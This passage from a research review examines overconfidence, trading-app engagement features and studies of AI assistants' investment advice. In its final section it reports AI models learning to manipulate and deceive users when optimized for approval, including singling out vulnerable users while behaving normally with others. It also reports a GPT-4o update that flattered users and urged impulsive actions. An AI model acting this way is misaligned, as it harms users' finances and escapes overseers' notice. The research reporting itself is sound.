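In *Managerial Miscalibration* (2013), Itzhak Ben-David, John Graham and Campbell Harvey measured overly narrow forecast ranges, a form of overconfidence that the option tests may miss. Over ten years, they asked finance chiefs for a range that had an 80% chance of containing the stock market's return over the coming year. The actual return fell inside the range only 36% of the time. Finance chiefs who gave narrow ranges for the market also tended to do so for their own companies' projects, and their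 companies invested and borrowed more.

The 36% figure depends partly on the decade, because everyone was forecasting the same market and a single crash could prove hundreds of ranges wrong at once. The comparison between companies is less affected because it concerns which finance chiefs gave narrower ranges than others. It also concerns borrowing, a more direct measure of risk than trading. Still, a company that already planned to expand may have hired a finance chief with firm opinions.

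### Rival explanations

The option tests use a risky choice as evidence of overconfidence, since an executive who keeps his stock options leaves more of his wealth in one company. If the same executive then makes more acquisitions, the simplest explanation might be that he likes risk, and he could do both with perfectly accurate beliefs.

Malmendier and Tate give several reasons to doubt that tolerance for risk explains the behavior of the executives they classed as overconfident. Executives who tolerate risk should be comfortable with borrowing, so their investment should depend less on the cash at hand, but these executives' investment depended more on it. Buying extra shares on top of an already concentrated position would take a preference for risk, which is rarer than tolerance. In their work on mergers, they add that an executive who prefers risk would have little reason to favor acquisitions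 that spread the company across different industries. However, they also found that overconfident executives were more likely to raise money through debt than through new shares, which weakens the first argument because tolerance for risk would predict the same thing.

Inside information about coming good news does not seem to explain why these executives waited. Those who held their options past the 67% mark beat the S&P 500 only 46% of the time, and the link between cash and investment was just as strong among executives who lost money by waiting. Malmendier and Tate also found evidence against the idea that these executives were simply slow to act. More than two-thirds of those who kept an option until its last year had made other transactions in their personal portfolios during the previous two years.

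Companies may choose their leaders for these traits, and this possibility is harder to rule out. A board that wants the company to grow through acquisitions may look for a bold chief executive, and its plans would then explain both the hire and the deals. Malmendier and Tate acknowledge this problem and reduce it by adjusting for company size, industry and, where the data allow, the company itself, but they could not assign chief executives to companies at random.

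Malmendier and Tate used press coverage to measure chief executives' confidence without relying on any financial choice. They counted how often articles described an executive as "confident" or "optimistic," and how often as "cautious," "conservative," "frugal" or something similar. Their main results on mergers held up with this measure. But journalists may call an executive confident because he makes bold deals, so the measure is not fully independent of the deals it is supposed to predict.

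Grežo (2020), in *Overconfidence and financial decision-making*, combined the results of 34 studies and found a statistically significant but small relationship between the two. It was strongest for investment, followed by trading and innovativeness. Studies that measured overconfidence indirectly found larger effects than those that measured it directly, and Grežo suggests that this has led researchers to overrate the importance of overconfidence. Indirect measures such as gender and late exercise of stock options may also reflect a taste for risk or excitement, which could explain the larger effects.

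### A laboratory test

An experiment can hold people's taste for risk constant. In *Overconfidence and Excess Entry* (1999), Colin Camerer and Dan Lovallo had groups of players decide privately whether to enter a market with room for only a few winners. The top-ranked entrants shared $50, and each of the other entrants lost $10. Chance determined the ranking in some rounds, while in others it depended on how well the players did on puzzles or trivia questions, which they answered only after making all their entry decisions.

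More players entered when skill determined the ranking. The same people faced the same prizes and losses in both kinds of round, so a general liking for risk cannot explain the difference. Many expected so much competition that the entrants as a group would lose money, but they entered anyway, apparently because they thought they would beat the others. The effect was stronger among people who had volunteered knowing that skill would matter. They seem to have forgotten that the other volunteers had also come because they thought they were good at trivia.

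This is the best evidence here that overplacement causes people to take a risk, though some players may just enjoy a contest of skill more than a lottery. The result also depends on the task, since too few people enter when a market looks hard.

Camerer and Lovallo changed the players' situation without changing their general level of confidence. The field studies compare people who differ in confidence over many years. An AI assistant that flatters its user would instead raise one person's confidence, perhaps only for an afternoon and about a single decision. We can't infer the size of that effect from the small relationship in Grežo's analysis. Even if a lasting trait has only a small effect on each of thousands of choices, a brief rise in confidence just before a founder signs a loan could matter a great deal.

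### When the added risk pays

Even if overconfidence leads to more risk, the result is not always worse. Malmendier and Tate note that overconfidence may create value outside mergers, for example by offsetting an executive's fear of risk. Shareholders can spread their money over hundreds of companies, but a chief executive has his job, and often most of his wealth, in one. He may turn down risky projects that shareholders want, so an executive who overrates his chances might accept them.

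David Hirshleifer, Angie Low and Siew Hong Teoh looked for this effect in *Are Overconfident CEOs Better Innovators?* (2012), using option and press measures similar to those above. Between 1993 and 2003, companies with overconfident chief executives had more volatile share prices, so they appear to have taken more risk. They also spent more on research and development and obtained more patents, and other inventors cited those patents more often. They produced more innovation than other companies even for the same research spending.

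The benefit appeared only in innovative industries, where there were presumably more good risks to take. It also went to the company, and a risk that is good for shareholders can still be excessive for the executive, who has far more to lose if the company fails. A private investor, or a founder who has put in her own savings, is similarly exposed and has no diversified shareholders to absorb the loss.

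## Trading apps: brokerage records and randomized tests

The studies of investors and executives test whether overconfident people take more risk, while research on trading apps tests whether a product's design can change how much risk its customers take. Many apps use notifications, rewards and ranked lists of stocks to encourage people to open the app or to trade. Regulators call these features digital engagement practices. The Ontario Securities Commission (OSC), a Canadian regulator, reviewed twelve trading platforms for *Digital Engagement Practices in Retail Investing* (2022). Eight showed users what other customers were buying or discussing, four had gambling-style features such as unpredictable prizes, and three gave points, badges or other small rewards.

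Brokerage records show what people do with real money, but customers choose their own app and decide when to use it. Experiments avoid this problem by assigning features at random, though usually with very little money at stake.

### What Robinhood's customers bought

Robinhood was the first US broker to offer commission-free trading on a simple mobile app. About half of its users were first-time investors. In early 2020, Robinhood users traded 40 times as many shares per dollar in their accounts as customers of the older broker Charles Schwab. This comparison is weak evidence of the app's effect, because people who already wanted to trade a lot may have chosen Robinhood.

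Barber, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Attention-Induced Trading and Returns*, looked for effects of the Robinhood app on trading. Until August 2020, Robinhood published how many of its users held each stock, and the website Robintrack recorded the numbers about once an hour. Barber and colleagues used 27 months of these counts and found that Robinhood users crowded into the same few stocks. The ten most popular purchases each day made up 35% of their net buying, compared with 24% for US retail investors in general.

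Robinhood's trading service failed three times in 2020, on March 2, March 3 and June 18. An outage is a natural experiment because something outside users' control determines who can trade, roughly as a lottery would. Researchers have used ChatGPT outages in a similar way. If Robinhood users chase attention-grabbing stocks more than other small investors do, an outage should reduce retail trading most in those stocks.

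This happened on March 2, when the service was down for almost the whole trading day. Across all stocks, retail investors' share of trades fell by 0.7 percentage points from its usual 12.1%. In the 50 stocks most likely to attract a rush of buyers, it fell by 4.9 points from 17.7%. But the outages show only what Robinhood users were trading, and those users might have picked the same stocks with any broker.

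Barber and colleagues isolated the app's influence using two quirks of Robinhood's "Top Movers" list, which shows the 20 stocks whose prices have changed most since the previous day's close. Robinhood put gainers and losers in one list, but most financial websites list them separately, and people search for gainers about twice as often as for losers. Robinhood users bought the biggest losers about as eagerly as the biggest gainers, while retail investors in general strongly preferred the gainers.

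This difference could just mean that Robinhood attracts more bargain hunters. But the list also leaves out companies worth less than $300 million, so a company worth $310 million can appear while a similar one worth $290 million cannot. Among stocks with similarly large price changes, Barber and colleagues found a jump in Robinhood buying just above the cutoff, but none at $250 million, where companies on both sides are too small for the list. This is good evidence that people bought some stocks because the app displayed them.

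The purchases often turned out badly. Barber and colleagues identified 4,884 "herding" episodes, in which the number of Robinhood users holding a stock rose unusually fast in one day. The stock gained an average of 14% that day, then trailed the market by an average of 4.7 percentage points over the next 20 trading days, or about a month.

Larger increases in the number of holders preceded greater losses. The average abnormal return was −1.8% after the number of holders rose by at least 10%, and −19.6% in the 45 cases where it rose by at least 750%. The losses appeared only in companies worth less than $1 billion, whose prices a crowd of small investors can move more easily.

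These results concern the quality of people's choices more than the amount of risk they took. Robintrack counted the holders of each stock, not the dollars they invested, so someone who put $50 of a $50,000 portfolio into a soaring stock counts the same as someone who put in everything. The counts also don't show when each person sold. Robinhood users as a group concentrated their buying, but any one of them might have held a well-diversified portfolio.

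### The crowd as a whole

*The Wisdom of the Robinhood Crowd* (Welch, 2022) used the same kind of data and reached a much more favorable conclusion. Robinhood users bought more stock when the market crashed in March 2020 and profited when it recovered. From mid-2018 to mid-2020, a portfolio that copied the crowd's combined holdings had good timing and good alpha (return beyond what common risk factors would predict).

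The findings are compatible because they describe different purchases. Welch found that users mostly favored heavily traded stocks, usually those of big companies. The average herding episode added about 1,100 holders to one stock, while Robinhood's users held more than 42 million positions in total by the end of the period. Barber and colleagues also found that the crowd's overall performance was neither reliably better nor worse than standard benchmarks.

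It would therefore be wrong to cite the −4.7% as the return of a typical Robinhood customer. Good average results don't show that the app was harmless either, because the average combines people who bought and held shares in a few large companies with people who repeatedly bought the day's most dramatic stock. The period also ended during a strong recovery, which raised returns for nearly anyone who had taken more market risk in March.

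### The Massachusetts complaint

In December 2020, Massachusetts securities regulators filed a complaint against Robinhood. As Barber and colleagues quote it, the complaint alleged "aggressive tactics to attract inexperienced investors" and the use of gamification (adding game elements to something that isn't a game) "to encourage and entice continuous and repetitive use of its trading application." Robinhood settled the case in 2024.

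The complaint is evidence of what regulators believed Robinhood was trying to do, but allegations and settlements don't measure how much the features changed anyone's trading. Some of the features are not in doubt. New members received a free share of stock after scratching off images that looked like a lottery ticket. Robinhood also offered only five charting indicators, the tools investors use to study past prices, while its competitor TD Ameritrade offered 489.

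The quoted allegations are about attracting beginners and keeping them engaged, which fits an engagement-optimized product. But a company can design an app for repeated use without intending its customers to take more risk. Finding out whether such an app increases risk requires data on what people bought.

### The same investors on their phones

In *Playing the market*, the UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) linked individual trading records from several apps. According to Finance Magnates' *FCA's Review Exposes Concerns over Push Notifications and Prize Draws*, apps with more engagement features tended to have younger, lower-income users who traded more and often earned poorer returns. But those apps may have attracted such users without changing how they behaved.

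Kalda, Loos and colleagues (2021), in *Smart(Phone) Investing?*, largely avoided this problem by comparing each investor with himself. They had records from two German banks for more than 18,000 customers who traded by smartphone at least once between 2010 and 2017. The records also covered the same people's trades by computer and other means, so Kalda and colleagues could compare purchases that one person made in one month on different devices:

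| | Average before using the app | Difference when buying by phone |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of buying a stock or stock fund | 68% | +15.9 points |
| Volatility of the asset | 22% | +7.4 points |
| Chance of buying a "lottery-type" asset | 12% | +5.6 points |
| Share of purchases in single securities instead of funds | 65% | +40.6 points |
| Chance of buying one of the past year's top 10% of performers | 17% | +8.7 points |

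A lottery-type asset has a low price, high volatility and a small chance of a very large gain. Assets that people bought by phone also had lower Sharpe ratios over the following year, meaning they earned less for each unit of volatility.

These differences are large, and volatility is a direct measure of risk. The effect on a whole portfolio would be smaller, because customers who used the app placed about 15% of their trades by phone. If their other trades stayed the same and all trades were the same size, the 7.4-point difference would raise the average volatility of everything they bought by about 1 point.

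Investors do not seem to have just moved risky trades they already planned from their computers to their phones, which would mean the app had no effect on their overall risk. If they had, their computer trades should have become safer once they started using the app. Kalda and colleagues found that trades made outside the app became slightly riskier. They also studied a bank that launched its app at different times for iPhones and Android phones, which customers could not control. The launch had almost no effect on trades made without a phone, which also suggests that investors were not just moving their risky trades.

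Still, investors chose which device to use for each trade. Someone who hears an exciting tip at dinner will probably buy on a phone, and the tip may explain the purchase better than the phone does.

Ranked lists don't seem to explain the German results. The effects were about as large when Kalda and colleagues excluded purchases of the day's biggest winners and losers, and when they looked only at mutual funds, which the apps did not feature prominently. Screen size made no clear difference. The effects lasted for years and were strongest after the exchanges closed for the day. Kalda and colleagues suggest that phones make it easier to act on intuition, especially in the evening, but bank records can't show how carefully investors were thinking.

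### Push messages and borrowed money

The most direct evidence on risk comes from customers' use of leverage, or borrowed money. In *Attention triggers and investors' risk-taking*, Arnold, Pelster and Subrahmanyam (2022) studied a broker that sent customers standardized messages about stocks, such as news of a sharp price move. The broker sold contracts for difference, which let customers bet on a stock's price and choose their leverage, so researchers can separate the decision to trade from the decision about how much risk to take.

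Arnold and colleagues compared the change after a message with the change over the same period without one (a difference-in-differences method). Trades that followed a message had 19 percentage points more leverage on average. If leverage is the size of the bet as a percentage of the customer's own stake, this is an extra $190 of exposure for every $1,000 staked. That increase is proportionally larger for someone who rarely borrows than for someone who already bets five times their stake.

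Some of the extra leverage may not have been excessive, since the messages contained information and a customer might reasonably make a larger bet after learning something new. But a standard message about a price that anyone could look up is unlikely to have given most customers a real advantage.

### Experiments on trading

Regulators in Canada and the UK have tested similar features in simulated markets. In its 2022 experiment, the OSC gave 2,430 Canadians $10,000 in play money to invest in six fictitious stocks over seven simulated weeks. Just over half already owned investments. Participants earned about $1 for taking part and up to $1.70 more depending on the final value of their portfolios. One group received 100 points for each purchase or sale, and 1,200 points were worth one cent. Another group saw a list of the three "most actively traded" stocks each week, and a control group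 saw neither feature.

The OSC ran a similar experiment with 3,509 people for *Gamification Revisited*, this time paying each about $2 plus up to $1.10. Some saw posts by other traders, such as one predicting "BIG gains" for a stock. Others saw how many users had bought and sold each stock, the trades of a "high performing" user they could copy, or a leaderboard that ranked them by weekly returns.

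Gathergood, Gilchrist and colleagues (2024), in *Digital engagement practices*, ran the FCA's experiment with 9,140 people in the UK, about half of whom used trading apps. Each received 50p to invest in nine assets, three each of low, medium and high risk. For the next five minutes, they could trade, paying a 2% fee on each trade, or earn a penny at a time by copying short strings of letters and numbers. Price changes were unpredictable, so the best strategy was to invest everything at the start and spend all five minutes copying.

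The FCA tested four features separately:

- Prices flashed red or green whenever they changed.
- A notification about a medium- or high-risk stock appeared every 15 seconds.
- A leaderboard showed the traders with the best returns.
- Purchases usually earned points that raised the chance of winning a £10 prize. Given the number of participants, a place in the draw was worth about a tenth of a penny.

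The features affected trading and risk differently:

| Feature | Number of trades | Risk |
|---|---|---|
| Points (Canada) | +39% | No change in diversification |
| List of most-traded stocks (Canada) | No clear effect | No change in diversification |
| Option to copy a trader (Canada) | No clear effect | Little scope to change, since the stocks were similarly risky |
| Leaderboard (Canada) | −14% | Little scope to change, since the stocks were similarly risky |
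| Notifications (UK) | +11% | Riskiest assets' share of trades up 3.5 points; final portfolio no riskier |
| Points and prize draw (UK) | +12% | Riskiest assets' share of trades up 2 points; final portfolio no riskier |
| Leaderboard (UK) | No clear effect | Final portfolio no riskier |
| Flashing prices (UK) | No clear effect | Final portfolio no riskier |

Tiny rewards can make people trade more. In a Canadian experiment, participants who earned points for trading made about seven more trades than the control group, though the points for those extra trades were worth only about 0.6 cents in total. The effect was three times as large as in the UK, possibly because trading was free in the Canadian experiment, while each trade cost 2% in the UK.

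But more engagement doesn't always mean more trading. The leaderboard reduced the number of trades in Canada. In the UK, all four features drew people away from the copying task, cutting their earnings from it by 8% to 25%, but only two clearly increased the number of trades. So a company that measures success by time in the app could make the app more engaging without making customers trade more often.

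### Experiments on risk

The Canadian experiments were mainly about which stocks people traded and how often. The OSC deliberately chose stocks with similar levels of risk, so participants could take more risk only by concentrating their money in fewer of them. People who saw a list of the most-traded stocks did 50% of their trading by value in those stocks, compared with 44% in the control group. In the second experiment, the stocks that the OSC promoted made up an 18% larger share of trading when people could copy another trader, and a 12% larger share when they saw other traders' posts.

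The UK experiment is a better test because its assets ranged from safe to very risky. Notifications and the prize draw led people to trade the riskiest assets more often, but they bought and sold them in similar proportions and ended up holding no more of them than the control group. At the end, high-risk assets made up about 30% of the average control portfolio. Anyone looking only at purchases would have concluded that notifications made people's portfolios riskier.

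Notifications mentioned only medium- and high-risk assets, so they may have drawn attention to those assets. That can't explain the effect of the prize draw, which rewarded purchases of any asset. Gathergood and colleagues conclude that engagement features might increase risk taking even when the reason isn't obvious. That seems fair for individual trades, but there was no overall effect on the final portfolio, which they had chosen in advance as the main measure of risk.

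The UK finding seems to conflict with the evidence on push messages and leverage. One explanation is that the UK participants could not borrow, and leverage was the form of risk that rose in the brokerage records. The broker's customers had also already chosen to trade a risky product with their own money, while the UK participants had 50p at stake and five minutes to trade.

Gathergood and colleagues also describe two experiments with features that resemble praise. In *Does Gamified Trading Stimulate Risk Taking?* (2021), Philipp Chapkovski, Mariana Khapko and Marius Zoican had people trade a virtual asset over four five-minute rounds. Congratulatory messages and achievement badges increased trading volume by 5.2%. The experiment also tested notifications that appeared after three price rises or falls in a row. Prices were random, so these notifications contained no useful information. Some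 participants ignored them, while others sold after a run of rises or bought after a run of falls, expecting the price to reverse. The OSC cites the experiment as evidence that a combination of game-like features can increase risk taking, but the 5.2% increase was in trading volume, not risk.

Marie-Hélène Broihanne's 2023 experiment for the French markets regulator measured risk taking directly by having participants repeatedly divide money between a risky asset and a safe one. Worthless badges for holding a risky portfolio led people to put more into the risky asset, and badges for a safe portfolio led them to put more into the safe one. Confetti and encouraging messages after trades had no effect on risk taking. Letting people copy the recent top performer increased it, perhaps because the leader of a short contest has often taken a big gamble that happened to pay off.

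Broihanne's badge results suggest that a reward's effect on risk depends on the behavior it rewards. The OSC's most recent work also uses engagement features to encourage caution. In 2026, the OSC ran an experiment with more than 4,000 Canadians, described in its *Ontario Securities Commission Publishes Research On Using Gamification To Improve Investor Outcomes*. Each participant built a hypothetical $10,000 portfolio from eight stocks, and Wealth Professional's *OSC research finds gamification can support better investor decisions* reports modest improvements in diversification. Investment Executive's *Gamification that's good for investors* reports that the OSC's review of possible safeguards found promise in adding a confirmation step before high-risk trades.

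### Whether some users responded more

None of these studies reports an interaction effect for overconfidence, which would be needed to show that app features affect overconfident people more than others. The studies compare people by financial literacy, experience, age and gender, and the results depend on both the feature and the outcome.

| Group | Where the effect was larger |
|---|---|
| People with low financial literacy | Number of trades with flashing prices or a leaderboard (UK experiment) |
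| Less experienced investors | Riskier purchases by phone (Germany); leverage after push messages |
| People under 35 | Share of the riskiest assets in the final portfolio, for all four features (UK experiment) |
| Men | Leverage after push messages |
| Women | Number of trades with notifications or a prize draw (UK experiment) |

In the UK experiment, the features had no overall effect on final portfolios, but people aged 18 to 34 ended up with riskier portfolios under every feature except flashing prices. The analysis looked for differences across several groups, features and outcomes, which makes it more likely that some arose by chance, so another experiment would need to confirm the result for younger people.

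People with low financial literacy aren't necessarily overconfident, because they may be aware of how little they know about investing. In the OSC's first experiment, 35% of participants rated their own financial knowledge as low or very low. In the experiment by Chapkovski and colleagues, people who preferred the game-like platform tended to have lower financial literacy, and their trading volume rose by 12.5%. They might have overrated their skill or just enjoyed the badges.

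Some of the brokerage research uses gender as a rough proxy for overconfidence, but those comparisons don't settle the matter either. The leverage results would support the claim, but the UK trading results would contradict it, because Gathergood and colleagues found no gender difference in how the features affected the riskiness of final portfolios.

The OSC already has data that could provide a first test. It asked participants to rate their financial knowledge and also gave them three questions with correct answers. Someone who rates her knowledge as very high and gets none of the questions right is probably overconfident. The OSC could check whether points increased trading more among such people, but it has not reported this comparison. Three questions are a crude measure, and the experiment could show little about risk, but about 800 people in each group might be enough to detect a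 large difference.

### What could carry over to an AI assistant

Trading apps influence people mainly by directing their attention, making trades easier and rewarding activity. An AI assistant could do all three without agreeing with its users.

Attention is the mechanism that most easily applies to AI assistants. If thousands of people ask an assistant for investment ideas and it names the same few companies, they may crowd into those stocks much as Robinhood users crowded into the Top Movers. This could happen even if the assistant contradicted every user's first idea, so evidence that AI users buy the same stocks would not show that sycophancy was responsible.

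An assistant can also make it easier to act by turning a vague idea into a plan within seconds, as ChatGPT did for Krafton's chief executive. One with access to a brokerage account could place the order too. Judging by the German smartphone data, this convenience could lead to riskier purchases. But a conversation can also slow people down. The OSC describes an automated investment service that showed customers, just before they confirmed a change, how much tax they would owe. By the company's own figures, customers who saw a bill of $5 or more were 62% less likely to go ahead. An assistant that mentioned a serious cost at the right moment might have a similar effect.

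Rewards are closer to flattery, but the comparison is loose. Points reward people for trading, while an assistant's praise may reward them for asking a question or having an idea. Broihanne's results suggest that general cheerfulness matters less than rewarding a particular choice. If the same is true of assistants, "What a great question!" would have little effect on risk-taking, while "Putting everything into one stock shows real conviction" could increase it. Evidence about badges can't establish this on its own, because an assistant also gives reasons, and people may trust its praise more than an app's confetti.

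None of the features tested depended on what the customer already believed. The push messages were standardized, and everyone in the points group could earn points the same way. The posts in the second OSC experiment come closest to an assistant's advice because they expressed opinions about stocks, but everyone in that group saw the same posts. To test the effect of agreement, the OSC would have to ask participants what they thought of each stock, then show them posts that matched their opinions.

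The companies' incentives also differ. A broker can profit when customers trade more, so it has a reason to encourage trading. The maker of a general-purpose assistant benefits when users like the answers and come back. A user who wants to be told to leave her savings alone may be just as satisfied with that answer as one who wants to be told to buy. A broker that adds an assistant to its app would have both incentives.

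Giving people points for each trade should make most of them trade more. An AI tool that agrees with its users could instead lead eager investors to take more risk and cautious investors to take less. Average risk might then stay the same, and a study that compares group averages, as most of the trading-app experiments do, would not detect either change.

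## Tests of AI assistants without users: agreement and investment advice

Researchers can test an AI assistant without users by sending it many prompts and comparing the answers. Some of these tests measure how readily it agrees, and others measure how risky its investment advice is.

### Training on approval

In an early study, *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), Mrinank Sharma, Meg Tong and colleagues examined the comparisons that companies use as training data. They found that people were more likely to prefer an answer if it matched the user's views. People and reward models also sometimes preferred a well-written sycophantic answer to a correct one.

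Marcus Williams, Micah Carroll and colleagues trained models directly on feedback from simulated users in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024). The models learned to manipulate and deceive users when doing so earned approval. Even when only 2% of the simulated users were vulnerable to manipulation, the models learned to identify and manipulate them while behaving normally with everyone else.

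If real assistants did the same with overconfident people, tests that average over all users would miss it. But simulated users are simpler than real ones, and users who are easy to manipulate are not necessarily overconfident.

The later work by Shapira and colleagues and Meta's test of heart reactions gave more mixed results.

### The GPT-4o update

The best-known case is an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, which OpenAI finished releasing on April 25, 2025. The update combined several changes, including new ways of using feedback, memory and fresher data. One added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

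The update did well in most of OpenAI's tests before release, and the small number of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model's behavior "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its release process. OpenAI released the update because of the users' reactions, and later said this was "the wrong call."

OpenAI said the updated model flattered people, validated doubts, fueled anger and urged impulsive actions. Urging impulsive actions is the most relevant to risk taking, but OpenAI did not report how often the model did this or whether any of the actions involved money.

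OpenAI changed ChatGPT's instructions late on Sunday, April 27, to limit the problem, and began restoring the previous version the next day. OpenAI's first account of the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributes the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback. The company promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction, test for sycophancy before each release, and block a launch over bad behavior even when users' ratings look good. It also planned to let users choose between several personalities, which could reduce sycophancy or increase it, since someone who dislikes being contradicted might choose the most agreeable one.

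The case shows that a company can release a more sycophantic model because users like it. It is weaker evidence about the effect of the thumbs-up signal, because OpenAI changed several things at once and did not publish a comparison isolating that signal. Users' ratings can also be a poor guide to the quality of financial advice. *High-Stakes Personalization* (2026) cites an experiment in which people preferred AI advisers with extroverted personas even when those advisers gave worse advice.

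In *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (August 2025), OpenAI says it cares less about time spent or clicks than about whether users get what they came for. But it also tracks whether they return daily, weekly or monthly, and treats this as a sign that ChatGPT is useful, though people may also return to a product because it flatters them.

A New York Times investigation, summarized in The Decoder's *OpenAI's drive to make ChatGPT more agreeable left it validating user delusions*, reported that OpenAI had tuned ChatGPT to make people use it more. The harms it describes are mental health crises, not financial losses.

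### Portfolios with no opinion from the user

An assistant could also lead people into risk without agreeing with them, by recommending risky investments to everyone. Winder, Hildebrand and Hartmann (2025), in *Biased echoes*, asked ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Microsoft's Copilot how an imaginary client should invest $10,000. The client was 15, 30 or 50 years old and willing to take few, some or many risks. The researchers sent each combination of age and risk tolerance to each assistant ten times, for 270 prompts in all.

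They compared the recommended portfolios with the Vanguard Total World Stock fund, which holds shares in companies around the world:

| Kind of risk | Assistants' portfolios | Benchmark fund |
|---|---|---|
| Concentration in one country | Over 93% of stock holdings in the US | 59% |
| Concentration in a few sectors | 5% more in technology and 8% more in consumer cyclicals, such as carmakers | — |
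| Trend chasing: money in the three stocks that people had recently traded most | Up to 28% | 9% |
| Active investment: single stocks and actively managed funds | Over 51% | 0% |
| Annual fees | Higher | 0.07% |

About 95% of the recommendations came with a disclaimer, such as a reminder to consult a financial adviser, but the advice itself was fairly assertive. Winder and colleagues later tested GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet and found similar problems, with even more concentration by sector and higher fees.

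Three further studies, all using ChatGPT, tested whether an extra sentence in the prompt would help:

- **"I don't want to pay any management fees."** This did not clearly reduce fees. Single stocks and actively managed funds still made up over 48% of the portfolio, and trend chasing did not fall.
- **A request to avoid common mistakes "such as lack of diversification, cluster risks, and active management."** This worked much better. Trend chasing fell to about the benchmark's level, and the actively invested share fell by over 32%. But US companies still made up about 80% of stock holdings, and fees remained above the benchmark.
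- **A request for responsible investments that benefit global society.** This reduced trend chasing and the US share, but shifted money into utilities, raised fees and increased active investment by over 29%.

The most effective sentence named the mistakes to avoid. An overconfident investor may be the least likely to add it, because someone who expects to pick winning stocks sees no reason to ask for fewer stocks.

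Some of these five measures do not measure risk in the usual sense. Fees are a cost, and the benchmark fund holds only stocks, so a portfolio could do worse on several measures and still be less volatile. A cautious portfolio can even score worse on the sector measure. When the client wanted little risk, Copilot put over 46% of the money into government bond funds, which counted as a high concentration in one sector.

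Over the following 18 months, the portfolios from ChatGPT and Gemini earned about as much per unit of volatility as the benchmark, while Copilot's earned less. Winder and colleagues think a boom in technology stocks probably helped the first two, so their returns in this period are weak evidence of how they would do in a technology crash.

### Forecasts of stock returns

Overly optimistic forecasts could lead to risky recommendations. Chen, Green and colleagues (2024), in *What Does ChatGPT Make of Historical Stock Returns?*, gave GPT-4o past returns for unnamed stocks and asked it to predict what would happen next. They compared its predictions with those of people on Forcerank, a website where users competed to rank ten stocks by their return over the coming week.

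Like the people, GPT-4o predicted that recent winners would keep winning. The stocks tended to reverse, so those it ranked higher tended to do worse. In the revised paper, Chen, Green and colleagues (2025) found the same pattern when they relabeled the returns as changes in cash flow. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro also extrapolated when forecasting the whole market. The most effective of several prompts reduced GPT-4o's extrapolation by only about 30%. That prompt had the model reflect on research about this mistake and then write its own instructions.

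GPT-4o was also too optimistic. Its return forecasts averaged 2.0% a month, but the stocks earned 1.12%. Suppose a savings account pays 0.3% a month. Under the standard portfolio rule, someone who believed the forecast would put about twice as much into stocks as someone who knew the true average.

The evidence on overprecision changed between versions of the paper. In the 2024 version, GPT-4o's 80% ranges contained the actual return 76.9% of the time, which is close to ideal. In the revision, which used a different sample, they contained it about 69% of the time. That is still far better than the 36% for the finance chiefs surveyed by Ben-David, Graham and Harvey, but the comparison is only rough, because the finance chiefs predicted the whole market a year ahead, while GPT-4o was given ten years of data and predicted single stocks one month ahead.

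Most of the extra misses were returns above GPT-4o's range. Returns landed above the range 19% of the time and below it 11% of the time, when each should happen 10% of the time. So GPT-4o judged the chance of a bad month fairly well, and the more worrying error is its average forecast, which was too high.

The prompts contained no opinion for GPT-4o to agree with, so its optimism and extrapolation must have come from something else, most likely patterns learned from its training data.

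### Advice compared with what people do now

Whether an assistant increases risk depends on what people would do without it. *AI Financial Advice* (Choukhmane, de Silva and colleagues, 2026) asked 1,000 US adults to write the prompts they would use to get advice on spending and investing. The study sent these prompts to GPT-5.2 and simulated what would happen to people who followed its advice throughout their lives.

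The advice would move most people closer to what standard economic theory recommends. Nearly everyone would own stocks, mostly through diversified funds instead of single companies or crypto, and the share of their money in stocks would fall with age after 45. Someone who now has only cash would take more risk, though probably not too much, while someone with everything in one stock would take less.

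Choukhmane and colleagues had considered that assistants built for engagement might "simply tell people what they want to hear." Their results suggest that this is not the main pattern in ordinary financial advice. Gemini 3 Flash and the newer GPT-5.6 Terra gave similar results.

Several things could explain the contrast with Winder and colleagues' results. GPT-5.2 is much newer than the models in the first study, which included GPT-3.5. Winder's prompt also asked for ticker symbols, which may have led the assistants to name individual companies. A portfolio can also be less diversified than a world stock fund but still better diversified than what many people own.

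GPT-5.2's advice still had weaknesses. It tended to let portfolios drift with the market, so the share of an investor's portfolio in stocks would grow after a long rise without anyone deciding to take more risk. It also recommended more stocks in response to men's prompts than women's. About two-thirds of the difference came from what the men and women wrote, and the rest appeared when the prompts were identical except for a label such as "I am a man."

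For single stocks and crypto, the whole difference in advice between men and women came from what they wrote. Overconfidence could therefore also affect the advice, because someone who is sure of their stock-picking ability may ask for different things. But Choukhmane and colleagues did not measure overconfidence or change how confident a prompt sounded.

### Advice that follows one answer

Ross and Lo (2026), in *One Size Fits None*, tested which facts about a client most affect an assistant's investment recommendations. They gave four OpenAI models 1,000 invented client profiles and 20 investment products to choose from. They then fitted a simpler statistical model to predict the recommendations and measured how much each fact contributed to that model's predictions.

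The client's stated risk tolerance mattered most for the amount in stocks:

| Model | Weight on stated risk tolerance | Weight with web search |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 88.2% | 80.8% |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 68.9% | 61.8% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 53.5% | 62.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 55.3% | 51.1% |

Ross and Lo use "heuristic collapse" to mean that a decision that should depend on many facts depends on only one or two. They measure it by squaring each fact's share of the weight and summing the squares. A score of 1 means a single fact decides everything. GPT-4o scored 0.78 for stocks, nearly all of it from risk tolerance, which had 88.2% of the weight (0.882² is about 0.78).

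Advisers should consider both how much risk clients want and how much they can afford to lose. A 70-year-old who needs the money next year may want to take large risks but be unable to recover from a loss.

Clients are the authority on their own preferences, so following a client's stated risk tolerance is not sycophancy. But that stated tolerance may also reflect mistaken beliefs. Ross and Lo note that investors tend to overstate their tolerance when the market is rising. A client who says she is happy to take large risks may just think her favorite stocks are safe. An assistant that takes her statement at face value would turn her overconfidence into a riskier portfolio, even if it never praised her or agreed with a forecast.

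Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026), in *Same Person, Different Advice*, tested how much AI models' investment advice depends on how people describe their willingness to take financial risks. They used a US survey that asked the same people about this in 2007 and 2009, and 41% changed their answer. Bakshi and colleagues gave seven current models the profiles of 800 households, changing only the answer to the risk question.

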